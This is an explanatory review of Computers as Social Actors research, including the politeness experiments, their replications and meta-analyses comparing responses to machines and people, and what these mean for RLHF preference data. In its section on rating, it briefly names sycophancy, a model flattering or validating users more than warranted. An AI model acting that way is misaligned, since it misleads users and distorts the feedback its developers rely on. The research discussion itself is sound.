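# Do people treat machines as social actors, and what does that mean for preference data?

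## What did the original experiments claim, and what is preference data?

Computers as Social Actors (CASA) is the claim that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are not people. The name also covers the research programme built on that claim, which Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, led from the early 1990s. They reported that people were polite to computers, accepted them as teammates and liked them more when they gave flattery. Today people hold long conversations with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developers use people's judgments of the answers to train later versions. These recorded judgments are usually called preference data. If people react to a chatbot partly as they would to a person, some of that reaction could end up in the data.

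### The recipe

Reeves and Nass (1996) describe their method in seven steps in *The Media Equation*. The experimenter looks up a finding about how people respond to each other, locates the sentence that states it as a rule, and replaces one of the people with "computer". For instance, the rule that people like praise even when they have not earned it becomes the prediction that people will like computers that flatter them. The experimenter makes the same substitution in the procedure, so if a human tutor praised students in the original study, a computer tutor praises them in the new one. The experimenter then runs the experiment, analyses it by the same standards as the original, and draws implications for theory and design. Reeves and Nass counted thirty-five such studies by 1996. Some concerned television and pictures, because their "media equation" was a broader thesis about media of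 all kinds, of which CASA is the part about computers.

*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) applies the recipe to teamwork. Social psychologists had found that a shared label and a shared fate make people feel part of a team. Fifty-six undergraduates, all familiar with computers, ranked twelve items, including a flashlight, a pistol and a quart of water, by their importance for desert survival. The researchers told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as their computer, and the other half that only their own work would count. Independently of this, they told half the students that they belonged to a "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the rest that they were individuals working with a "green computer".

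Each student then exchanged views with the computer about every item. The computer displayed the same information in all conditions and used a fixed rule to derive its rankings from the student's own (it put the student's second item fifth, for example), so it disagreed with everyone to the same degree. Afterwards the students ranked the items again. Those who shared an evaluation with the computer felt more like part of a team, thought its information was better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to its suggestions. The blue label had no detectable effect.

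Nass and colleagues suggested that a label might also have no effect among people when they have no shared stake, but they did not test this. The experiment reproduced only one of the two human findings it tested with computers. That result could also have a more ordinary explanation, since a student whose mark depends on a computer has a practical reason to pay attention to it, whether it is a teammate or a tool.

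### The strong claim

Reeves and Nass drew a very broad conclusion from their studies. "All people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media," they wrote, and they included children, students, business people and technology experts. They argued that for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain had no need to evolve a way to tell people from imitations. Even plain text on a black-and-white screen was enough to trigger a social response.

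On this account, experience with computers should make no difference. In Reeves and Nass's politeness experiments, people rated a computer more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating. Reeves and Nass deliberately chose participants who used computers daily, many of whom wrote programs, and who would have known as well as anyone that a computer has no feelings to hurt.

As an exception, the book allows that people can override the social response by thinking about it and treat a computer as a tool. Reeves and Nass held that this takes effort, is hard to keep up, and tends to fail when people are tired or distracted. They compared it to watching a frightening film while repeating that it is only a film, which works but makes the viewer lose track of the story.

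Reeves and Nass also insisted that none of this was anthropomorphism. The word usually means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human, but they used it more narrowly for the mistaken belief that an object is human, which they considered rare. Their participants knew what a computer was and behaved socially anyway. Later researchers call this a mindless response, meaning an automatic social reaction without any belief that the machine is a person. But in *Computers Are Social Actors*, the abstract of an earlier talk, Nass (1992) had described people who knew computers well and applied social rules to them as exhibiting "anthropomorphism".

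A participant's statement that computers have no feelings does not contradict CASA, because the theory predicts that people who say this will still behave socially towards computers. Self-reports can therefore do little to refute CASA, and tests of it must rely mainly on behaviour.

*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) draws two further conditions for applying the theory from the papers of Nass and his co-workers. First, the machine must present enough social cues, meaning features that resemble human social behaviour, such as a name, small talk or the word "I". Second, the user must perceive the machine as a source of messages and not merely as a channel for somebody else's. In their example, a stapler with googly eyes glued to it does not qualify. Gambino and colleagues concede that nobody has defined "enough", so a defender of CASA can answer any failed experiment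 by saying that the machine had too few cues. That reply is weakest when an earlier experiment found the effect with the same cues.

### Three claims in one

The statement that people treat computers like people combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The most modest claim is that people react to social cues from a machine at all. To test it, an experimenter randomly assigns people to two versions of a situation that differ only in the cue, such as a computer that praises them and one that does not, and compares what they do or how they rate the computer. A reliable difference between the groups is enough to support the claim. Most of the original experiments had this form.

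Claiming that people react to a machine as strongly as they would to a person goes much further, and testing it requires a human partner in the same experiment. A test of flattery would need four groups: praise from a person, no praise from a person, praise from a computer, and no praise from a computer. Researchers could then compare how much difference praise makes in each case. Nass and colleagues wrote that being in a team with a computer has the same effects as being in a team with another human, but none of their students had a human partner. They had shown that their results pointed in the same direction as those from earlier studies of people. Even with a human partner in the experiment, finding no difference between human and computer would not establish equality unless the sample was large enough to rule out any difference worth caring about.

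Griffin raised a related doubt in a textbook chapter also titled *The Media Equation*, like the book. The recipe borrows from a branch of psychology that studies how one person responds to a stimulus from another, but many communication scholars study how two people build a shared meaning. Griffin thought the equation would remain closer to a metaphor until somebody tried it on findings about shared meaning.

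Another claim is that people react without thinking. The book's main support for this is interviews after the politeness experiments, in which participants denied that they had changed their ratings, or ever would, to be polite to a computer. Either an automatic reaction or deliberate politeness that people were embarrassed to admit would produce such denials. The theory suggests a better test. If treating a computer as a tool takes effort, people who are busy with a second task should react more socially than people with time to reflect.

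The same gap weakens some evidence against CASA. Gambino and colleagues point out that the studies challenging it did not establish whether participants were acting mindlessly. The participants may have noticed they were dealing with a machine and decided to treat it as one.

The modest claim matters most for preference data. Even if people react to machines far more weakly than they do to each other, and perhaps fully consciously, their reactions could still skew a large set of judgments if they always pushed in the same direction.

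### Replication and effect size

Much of the later evidence comes from attempts to repeat the early findings. A direct replication keeps the procedure and materials as close as possible to the original. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different procedure or technology. According to *Conceptual replication*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of research terms, the aim is often to find the conditions that limit an effect. The boundary between the two types is not sharp.

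The distinction matters in this field because the technology keeps changing. Repeating a 1990s experiment on a desktop computer tests whether the original finding holds for people now. Running it on a voice assistant tests whether the idea extends to a newer machine, and a positive result there does not confirm the original finding. For decades, researchers ran almost only the second kind of test. Heyselaar (2023) presented *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* as the first direct replication of a CASA experiment, almost thirty years after the original. The replication was not exact, because the original model of computer was no longer available.

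When a direct replication fails, the first result may have been a fluke, or people may have changed since. A conceptual replication may also fail because the new version left out something that mattered.

To compare results across experiments, researchers use an effect size. The most common one here is Cohen's d:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation within the groups

Suppose one group gives a computer an average rating of 6 out of 10, another gives it 5, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2. Then d is 0.5, because the means differ by half a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, although *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that these values are arbitrary and that a small effect can have large consequences. Hedges' g corrects d for bias in small samples. Unlike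 test statistics such as t, d does not grow with the number of participants when the underlying difference stays the same.

A small study can still estimate d imprecisely. The teamwork paper reports only test statistics, but with equal groups of 28 they imply a d of about 0.9 for the effect of a shared evaluation on conformity to the computer. That is large by the usual convention, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.4, or from fairly small to very large. An experiment of that size can show that an effect exists, but it provides little evidence about whether the effect is as large as it would be with a human partner.

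### From a judgment to a training signal

Developers collect preference data because they cannot write a formula for a good answer. A program can check a sum, but not whether an explanation is clear or a tone is kind. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, even when they could not have written either. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, named after the method (RLHF), describes how developers use this ability.

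In a pairwise comparison, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The person may also rate how much better it is. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". In early work on its Claude models, Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Developers commonly discard these ratings before training and keep only which response won. The winner may not be good, or even correct, because it was only judged better than the other response.

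In a single-response rating, a person judges one response on its own, with a score from 1 to 5 or a thumbs up or down. Lambert reports that common practice is to train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. Developers can also train on ratings by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one, or by using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that uses thumbs up and down without pairing.

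The judgments come from paid workers and ordinary users. ChatGPT has shown users two answers and asked which they preferred. The public site Arena collects votes in the same way, though companies may use such votes only to evaluate models, not to train them. First-party raters judge responses in their own conversations, while third-party raters judge responses written to somebody else. Lambert, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than is warranted.

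The next step is to turn the comparisons into scores. A reward model is a model trained on preference data to predict how highly people would rate a response. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, r. The standard way to fit it uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

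The sigmoid turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50 per cent. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73 per cent.

Training works in reverse, from choices to scores. The training procedure adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a rater picked A in the example, the procedure slightly widens the gap between the two scores. If the rater picked B, to which the model had given a probability of 27 per cent, it makes a larger correction in the opposite direction. Over many thousands of comparisons, the features that raters reliably favour come to earn higher scores.

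During fine-tuning, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure changes the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The method is practical because no person needs to look at each new response, but this also means that the procedure has no information about why a response scores well. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of an accompanying course that the single number compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's psychology and the interface they used.

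Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Outsiders also don't know what proportions of the judgments behind the latest models came from humans and from AI.

### A rater is a person reacting to a machine

Reeves and Nass foresaw part of the problem, though they had product testing in mind. They advised against having a computer ask for opinions of a product it has just demonstrated, because people will give kinder answers than their real views. They recommended using a paper questionnaire or a second computer instead. To keep people from being polite to a human interviewer who had helped them, they suggested showing two products and asking about the differences, reasoning that people who are busy comparing don't think about what would be polite to say.

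A thumbs-up button beneath a chatbot's reply is close to the arrangement they warned against, and a pairwise comparison resembles their remedy. However, they inferred the remedy from the politeness experiments and reported no test of it. A comparison also doesn't remove social cues from the responses themselves, since one answer may be warmer or more flattering than the other.

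## Are people still polite to a machine that asks how well it did?

Reeves and Nass explained the idea behind their politeness experiments with an imagined telephone call. If one of them rang a reader to ask how she liked their book, she would probably say it was fine, but she might be less generous if somebody else asked. They tested whether people show computers the same courtesy, and the test became a standard example of CASA.

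### Twenty facts and a boastful computer

Nass, Moon and Carney described the full procedure in 1999, after a first report in 1994. Each student used a computer for a session of tutoring, testing and scoring. The experimenter explained that the program would choose from 1,000 facts about American culture and show fewer on topics the student already knew. The program then displayed 20 facts, such as that 43 per cent of American teenagers kiss on the first date, and the student marked on a three-point scale how much they had known about each. In reality, everyone saw the same 20 facts in the same order. The cover story was meant to make students feel they were interacting with the computer and not just reading from it.

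The students then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions, supposedly drawn at random from 5,000. One question was what percentage of Americans marry their high school prom date. None of the questions had a correct answer, though the students believed they all did, so the experimenters could give everyone the same score of 8 out of 12. The computer went through the questions one by one and praised its own teaching, for example by stating that it had "provided very useful facts" and had therefore performed extremely well. This made the polite opinion obvious. The researchers kept other social cues to a minimum by showing no pictures of people and using "this computer" instead of "I" in the text.

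Finally, the students rated the session on 21 adjectives, including competent, friendly, helpful and fair. Ten answered on the computer they had just used, ten on an identical computer elsewhere, and ten on paper. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Answers also varied less on the same computer, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 points per item, compared with 2.5 on the other one. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that honest opinions vary more than white lies do.

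The difference in ratings had a t statistic of 3.5. Multiplying t by the square root of (1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, gives the effect size d. For two groups of ten, that factor is 0.447, so d is about 1.6, twice the conventional threshold for a large effect.

With ten people per group, t has to exceed 2.10 to be statistically significant, which corresponds to a d of 0.94, so an experiment of this size could hardly have reported anything but a large effect. If the true effect were 0.3, the experiment would reach significance only about one time in ten, and would then overestimate the effect at least threefold, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Even taken at face value, the result has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.6. Nass and his co-workers did find the effect twice, once with a computer that spoke and once with text alone. Two such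 results are harder to attribute to chance than one, although both came from the same laboratory and from equally small groups.

### The 2022 repeat

Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people from the participant pool of Radboud University in the Netherlands, following the original scripts. 74 people rated the computer on the machine they had used, and 58 rated it on an identical one in the next room. Both groups gave it an average of 5.7. The effect size was d = −0.03, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from the one CASA predicts. The spread of the answers did not differ detectably either, at 2.2 points on the same computer and 2.1 on the other.

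With groups of 74 and 58, the 95 per cent interval for d runs from about −0.37 to 0.31. It does not overlap with the interval from the original Stanford experiment, so an effect of that size did not occur in this sample.

The study could have missed a small effect. Heyselaar chose a sample size that gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium effect (d = 0.5). For a true effect of 0.2, the chance was only about one in five, and raising it to 80 per cent would have taken nearly 400 people in each group. The paper's title, that the theory "no longer applies" to desktop computers, is therefore stronger than the data justify. "No longer" also assumes that the theory once applied. Heyselaar thinks that social responses fade as a technology becomes familiar, but a small, stable effect that the first experiment greatly overestimated would also explain both results.

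### Could the repeat have missed real politeness?

The two experiments used different hardware, and Heyselaar's was a modern Dell workstation with a 24-inch screen. Explaining the different results by the hardware would do little to defend CASA, because a theory that works only on a particular generation of desktop computers would be much less interesting.

The students were different too. The original participants were Stanford undergraduates in the early 1990s, whose extensive computer experience consisted largely of e-mail and word processing. The Dutch sample had an average age of 22.7 and was about three-quarters female. Students in Nijmegen may also have found facts about American dating less useful, but both groups in the repeat saw the same facts, so this would have lowered both averages without changing any gap between them. The sample could explain the result only if these students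 were less polite to computers than the Stanford students were, which would contradict the strong form of CASA.

A more serious objection is that participants may have been polite on both computers because they supposed the first had access to whatever they typed into the second. In the early 1990s, moving to another machine meant getting away from the first, but Heyselaar points out that people now tend to assume everything is connected through the cloud.

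The averages fit this explanation fairly well. Both Dutch groups scored close to the original polite group's 5.6 and well above the original honest group's 4.5. The spread of their answers, at 2.1 and 2.2 points, was also closer to the polite group's 2.0 than to the honest group's 2.5. However, comparing raw averages across different people and three decades gives only weak evidence, and the Dutch students may simply have liked the session more.

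The original experiment's questionnaire on paper could have helped to settle the matter, since people don't expect a computer to see what they write on paper. If both computer groups had been polite, a third group answering on paper should have given lower ratings. Heyselaar left this condition out because people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness. That is a fair concern, but without the condition we cannot tell whether people were polite to both computers or to neither.

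When the machine runs in the cloud, it is also unclear whom people are being polite to. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, asked whether people who apply social rules to a computer are responding to the machine itself, an unseen programmer or a person in another room. Students who think a researcher will read their answers may be kind to the researcher. Their ratings would then be inflated, but not because they treat the computer as a social actor.

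### Robots, phones and websites

The FORRT online replication atlas entry *Are People Polite to Computers?* lists only one replication of the 1999 paper, a robot experiment by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), and records it as failed. The entry is incomplete because it leaves out Heyselaar's study.

The robot experiment took place at the Bundeswehr University Munich in 2017 and 2018, with 107 students. Each student talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from another room. Pepper asked about pets and favourite colours, and said that the bare laboratory walls made it uncomfortable and that it planned to paint them glitter-pink. Afterwards, either Pepper, a different humanoid robot or a tablet read out questions about how likeable Pepper was and how good the conversation had been, and the students gave their ratings aloud.

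If people are polite to robots, they should have rated Pepper highest when it asked about itself, but they did not reliably do so. The table compares these results with those of earlier experiments on other machines. A positive d means people gave higher ratings when the machine or website asked about itself.

| What people rated | People in the study | Who asked in the comparison group | Difference in ratings (d, with 95% interval where reported) |
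|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: likability | 107 | A different robot | 0.41 (−0.07 to 0.88) |
| Robot: likability | 107 | A tablet | −0.06 (−0.54 to 0.41) |
| Robot: quality of conversation | 107 | A different robot | 0.07 (−0.40 to 0.54) |
| Robot: quality of conversation | 107 | A tablet | −0.38 (−0.86 to 0.10) |
| Smartphone | 108 | A different phone | No significant difference (p = 0.82) |
| Smartphone | 108 | The participant's own phone | 0.57 (0.10 to 1.04) |
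| Computer | 72 | A different computer | No significant difference |
| Website | 72 | A different website | 0.49 (0.02 to 0.96) |
| Virtual agent: competence | 63 | A questionnaire in the same room | 0.66 |

None of these effects is close to 1.6. People rated the virtual agent, a life-sized animated man called Max, as more competent when he asked the questions himself, but they didn't rate him higher on friendliness or the other two qualities. With four ratings tested, one can easily come out significant by chance.

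Heyselaar lists the phone and website studies among those that found a CASA effect. Both found a difference, but not the one Nass and his colleagues had reported between a machine and another of the same kind. In the phone study, people gave lower ratings when they answered on their own phone, which the researchers attributed to people feeling closer to their own device and being more honest on it. In the website study, which website asked the question made a difference, but which computer people used made no detectable difference. Perhaps people no longer think of the computer as the thing they are dealing with, which would also fit the suspicion that moving to another computer no longer feels like moving away from the first. This is only a guess, because the interval for the website effect nearly reaches zero.

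The robot experiment has weaknesses that might hide a real effect. Its sample size was based on an expected medium to large effect, but detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology would have taken about 222 participants. The average rating for conversation quality was already above 4 on a five-point scale, which left little room for politeness to raise it. Participants also had to say their ratings aloud, so some may have held back criticism regardless of which device was asking. The intervals in the table are wide enough to include small effects and some medium ones.

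Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger tested a related idea in three much larger studies, each with more than 1,000 participants. They varied the social cues in web and telephone surveys, for example by adding pictures or a voice, to see whether people would present themselves in a better light to a more human-like interface. Across the three studies they found only one significant effect, and it was very small. Participants did not rate the machine, so the studies did not test the politeness effect, but they do suggest that adding a few human touches to an interface changes people's answers very little.

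### How people write to chatbots

Many people say they are polite to chatbots. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Doesn’t Care if You’re Polite to It. You Should Be Anyway* cites a December 2024 survey in which about 67 per cent of American users said they were. Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* describes an earlier, informal online poll by Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, in which nearly half of the respondents said they were often polite to the chatbot and about 16 per cent said they "just give orders".

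Their conversations give a different impression. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot, sampled at random from two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, an AI model did the labelling and the researchers saw only grouped results. It put the user's tone in each conversation into one of five categories:

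| Category | Meaning | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Rude | Dismissive, condescending or hostile | 0.9% |
| Blunt | Terse commands or bare requests, with no softening and no acknowledgement of the answers | 81.5% |
| Neutral | Matter-of-fact, without the usual politeness markers | 11.6% |
| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedged requests or appreciation | 5.6% |
| Deferential | Excessively polite or apologetic | 0.4% |

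The label "blunt" sounds harsher than it is, since it covers messages like "capital of Mongolia", which would offend few people. It is also hard to distinguish from "neutral", because neither includes a please or a thank you. It is safer to combine the two and say that the model found no conventional courtesy in about 93 per cent of conversations and some in about 6 per cent.

The labels deserve some caution. For each category system, Shao and colleagues compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations from a public dataset. The labels matched 56 per cent of the time at first, and the researchers then rewrote the instructions until they all matched. Full agreement on the examples used to write the instructions is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. The researchers also could not check the labels against the Claude conversations. An error rate of a few per cent would hardly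 affect the blunt category, but it could change the polite one a good deal.

The surveys and the logs could both be right, because the surveys count people and the logs count conversations. This would be the case if two-thirds of users were courteous in one conversation out of eleven and everyone had equally many conversations. Alternatively, people may remember themselves as more polite than they are, or habits may have changed since the surveys. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) suggests that people have changed how they address chatbots as they have become used to them. That is plausible, but the surveys and the Claude study differ too much in method to establish a trend.

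In *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, Lima and Morisseau (2025) pointed out that outsiders could not measure how often people abuse assistants such as Siri and Alexa, because the companies that run them do not release the conversations. Rudeness appears to be rare on Claude.ai, at least. The true share may be somewhat above 0.9 per cent, since Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5 per cent of the total, before sharing the data.

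Courtesy also varies within a conversation. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users seldom began with "please". Its use rose steeply after the first message and then fell again, while "thank you" typically came in the last message. Between people, "please" usually comes with the first request. The paper proposes that users begin as if they were using a search engine and then slip into treating the chatbot more like a person. But the rise could also occur because people often write a second message when the first answer was wrong, and "please" is a common way to insist. People who continue a conversation may also differ from those who leave after one answer.

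### Why a polite prompt is not an inflated rating

The Claude study does not establish that people have stopped being polite to machines, or that their ratings are honest. The original experiment measured politeness through ratings rather than courteous wording. Students rated adjectives on a numerical scale, and they were being polite when they chose a higher number than they would have given elsewhere. To detect this, the researchers needed a second group that answered the same questions under different conditions. A log of conversations contains no such comparison, because it does not record what the user would have told somebody else about the answer.

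How politely someone writes prompts may not predict how leniently they rate the answers. Someone who types bare commands may still feel mean about clicking a thumbs-down, while a person who always writes "please" may do so from habit, or in the hope of a better answer, and give strict ratings. People can also be polite while complaining. One prompt in *How To Do Things With Prompts* begins "Great work thank you, great length!" and then tells the chatbot what to stop doing.

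Courteous wording can also change the answer. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) sorted the users in 30 cooking conversations into styles ranging from "hyperpolite" to "hyperefficient". They then simulated 18,000 conversations in such styles with three language models. Replies to prompts that sought engagement were up to 90 per cent longer than replies to hyperefficient ones and contained 38 per cent more pieces of information, but less information for their length. So if polite users gave higher ratings, they might be inflating them or rating different answers.

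*Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* comes closer to connecting courtesy with ratings. It describes an experiment in which a chat program suggested replies for users to send after the chatbot's response. The suggestion expressed gratitude in one condition and merely acknowledged the response in another, while a third condition had no suggestion. Participants who used the grateful suggestion reported that the chatbot had followed their instructions and made an effort, and they were afterwards more willing to use chatbots frequently. They thanked the chatbot after it had finished responding, so the thanks could not have improved the response they were judging.

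This suggests that a small social gesture can raise a person's opinion of an answer, but the effect may come from something other than politeness in Nass's sense. People who have just thanked someone may look for reasons the thanks were deserved, and suggesting that they say thanks also hints that the answer was good. Participants also chose whether to send the suggestion, and those who were already satisfied may have been more likely to send it.

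Neither the thanking experiment nor the studies of conversations test whether people rate a language model more kindly when it asks for the rating itself. The robot experiment varied who asked, but a person controlled the robot's scripted speech. A proper test would give people the same answers from the same chatbot and randomly vary who requests the rating. The chatbot could ask in its own words, a neutral panel on the page could ask, or people could give their ratings on a separate site they believe is unconnected to the chatbot. The answers should be mediocre, because satisfied people would give high ratings whoever asked. For a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, the researchers would need nearly 400 people for each version, which is a small experiment for a company with millions of users.

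## How closely do responses to machines match responses to people?

The politeness experiments had no human partner to compare the machines with. Since the early 2000s, researchers have made that comparison in well over a hundred studies, giving some participants a human partner and others a robot, an animated character or a text chatbot in the same role.

### Matched partners

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 468 effect sizes from 146 such studies. The review included a study only if the machine and the person played the same role and performed equally well, although their voice and appearance could differ. In one study, participants gave an impromptu speech and then heard feedback from either a robot or a human. Both followed the same script and were the same height, and the human had practised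 speaking at the robot's pace.

Participants also had to take part in the interaction or imagine doing so from a written scenario. Zhou and colleagues left out studies in which people only judged something a machine had produced, so their results apply more directly to first-party raters than to third-party raters.

They sorted the responses into 23 types and ran a separate meta-analysis for each. The table gives the main results. A negative g means people showed less of the response with a machine. I² is the share of the variation between results that sampling error cannot explain, and values of 25, 50 and 75 per cent count as low, moderate and high. The Bayes factor compares how probable the data are with and without an average difference, so "13 to 1 against" means the data are 13 times as probable without one.

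| Response | g (95% interval) | Studies | I² | Bayes factor for or against a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour (helping, sharing) | −0.65 (−0.82 to −0.48) | 9 | 22% | 6,003 to 1 for |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 (−0.48 to −0.27) | 8 | 0% | 1,726 to 1 for |
| Agency attributed to the partner | −0.71 (−1.16 to −0.25) | 11 | 95% | 17 to 1 for |
| Responsibility attributed to the partner | −0.51 (−0.72 to −0.30) | 12 | 82% | 512 to 1 for |
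| Perceived competence | −0.46 (−0.61 to −0.30) | 23 | 78% | 10,296 to 1 for |
| Perceived likeability | −0.35 (−0.54 to −0.16) | 28 | 88% | 41 to 1 for |
| Sense of a real social partner | −0.28 (−0.52 to −0.05) | 9 | 68% | 3 to 1 for |
| Trust, as people report it | −0.11 (−0.23 to 0.01) | 25 | 77% | 3 to 1 against |
| Trust, in behaviour | −0.02 (−0.16 to 0.12) | 18 | 61% | 13 to 1 against |
| Alignment with the partner | −0.00 (−0.10 to 0.09) | 22 | 33% | 19 to 1 against |
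| Self-disclosure | 0.03 (−0.16 to 0.21) | 9 | 45% | 11 to 1 against |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 (−0.18 to 0.01) | 13 | 32% | 4 to 1 against |
| Task performance | 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) | 23 | 46% | 16 to 1 against |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | 0.09 (−0.12 to 0.29) | 19 | 95% | 6 to 1 against |

Prosocial behaviour includes adapting to a partner's point of view in a joint task and sharing money in dictator games, where one player alone decides how to split a sum. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.65 means about 74 per cent of people with a human partner behaved more generously than the average person with a machine. Moral engagement covers moral acts, moral intentions and feelings of guilt. Alignment includes taking a partner's advice and matching their speech or movements.

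### A stricter test than CASA needs

These comparisons test whether people treat machines the same way they treat other people. A negative g does not contradict CASA's most modest claim, which is only that people react to social cues from machines at all. Suppose praise makes people like a partner one point more, whether the partner is a person or a computer, but people like computers one point less to begin with. Zhou and colleagues would record lower liking for the computer, even though the praise worked equally well with both.

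The results are evidence against the idea that people treat computers exactly as they treat people. The machines in these studies performed as well as the humans, but people still shared less with them and felt less guilt.

A g near zero is weaker support for CASA than it looks, because when two partners perform equally well, someone who wants to do well at a task has the same practical reason to rely on either. They don't need any social feeling towards the machine. Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that people value machines as much as humans for what they can do, but not for their own sake. That fits most of the table, though it does not obviously explain why people disclosed as much about themselves to machines as to people.

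A general tendency to think less of machines should have little effect on preference data, because raters usually compare two machine-written answers and a constant deduction lowers both equally. The weaker moral engagement with machines may matter more. People who feel less guilt towards a machine should have less reason to be polite when they rate it, but this is an inference, since the meta-analysis did not include ratings given out of politeness.

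### How firm is "no difference"?

Bayes factors help distinguish a real absence of difference from a difference that the studies were too small to detect. By the scale Zhou and colleagues use, the evidence for no average difference is strong for alignment, self-disclosure and trust measured by behaviour. The evidence on self-reported trust is ambiguous, and a modest preference for humans remains possible.

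However, the Bayes factors depend on the size of difference assumed under the alternative hypothesis, which here includes a 50% chance that the difference exceeds 0.7 in either direction. With that assumption, they do little to distinguish a true difference of 0.1 from no difference. The confidence intervals are more informative. The interval for trust in behaviour runs from −0.16 to 0.12, so the average difference is probably below the conventional threshold for a small effect.

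An average near zero can also result from differences that cancel out. The trust studies had an I² of 61 per cent, so people probably trusted the machine more than the human in some of them and less in others. Results for prosocial behaviour and moral engagement varied much less, but with only nine and eight studies respectively, considerable variation could go unnoticed.

Some of the variation is related to the setting. People found machines less likeable than humans in service encounters and games, but the gap was not significant in teaching or plain conversation. The gap in perceived competence was smaller when people interacted through a computer than face to face, and the gap in perceived agency was no longer significant. A text chat resembles the conditions with the smaller gaps. However, these comparisons are between different sets of studies, which may differ in other ways. In the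 research on responsibility, every online study used an imagined interaction and every laboratory study used a real one, so the two effects cannot be separated.

### Older machines

Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, and none of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria. Most of the machines ran on fixed rules or older forms of machine learning, or had a hidden human operator. Most participants met their partner only once. The results therefore reflect how people treated machines before language models, and Zhou and colleagues offer them as a benchmark for later studies.

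They did not preregister the review, and they devised the 23 categories after seeing what the studies had measured, but before calculating any averages. If people responded to machines as they do to other people, we would expect about one of the 23 analyses to reach significance by chance. Seven did, six of them by a wide margin. The seventh, the sense of a real social partner, also depended on how the researchers filled in missing results. They tested for publication bias only in categories with at least ten studies, so they did not test for it in prosocial behaviour or moral engagement.

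Newer experiments with language models often have no human partner for comparison. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, found that students expected ChatGPT's voice mode to notice sarcasm it had no means of detecting. People also make this mistake with each other, but the study did not test both cases side by side.

### Customers complain and buy anyway

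Marketing researchers have compared machines with human employees even more often. In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026) combined 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms that only return a result, such as a loan decision. They searched for studies up to June 2023 and did not require the machine and the employee to perform equally well.

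The effects are reported as correlations (r). For two groups of equal size, the standardised difference is d = 2r / √(1 − r²), which is about twice r when r is small. The average across all responses was r = −0.13, or a d of about −0.26. Customers saw machines as much less humanlike (r = −0.38, d about −0.8), less warm (r = −0.23) and somewhat less competent (r = −0.14). They also judged the machine more harshly than the company that used it (r = −0.19 against −0.07).

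For customer behaviour such as choosing an adviser or buying a product, however, the averages lay between −0.01 and −0.04, and none differed significantly from zero. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of machines but choose them and buy from them as if they were dealing with people.

That conclusion is less secure for chatbots. Of the 92 behavioural effects, 68 concerned algorithms and only eight concerned chatbots. About 70 per cent of all the studies used imagined scenarios. Studies that measured purchases often did not measure warmth, so the contrast between what people think and what they do partly reflects differences between experiments.

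The finding is consistent with the lower generosity in the other meta-analysis, because people can buy something useful from a machine without being kind to it. Customers sometimes preferred the machine. For embarrassing purchases or questions, the statistical model of Gelbrich and colleagues predicts a clear advantage for chatbots over human employees (r = 0.28). They attribute this to people not expecting a machine to judge them. Bad news, such as a refused loan, also narrowed the gap for all three kinds of machine.

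Social cues had mixed effects. Chatbots with a name came closer to human employees, while those with a more humanlike picture did worse, especially if the picture looked like a cartoon. These comparisons are again between studies, so the named chatbots may have differed from the others in more than their names.

### Returning a favour

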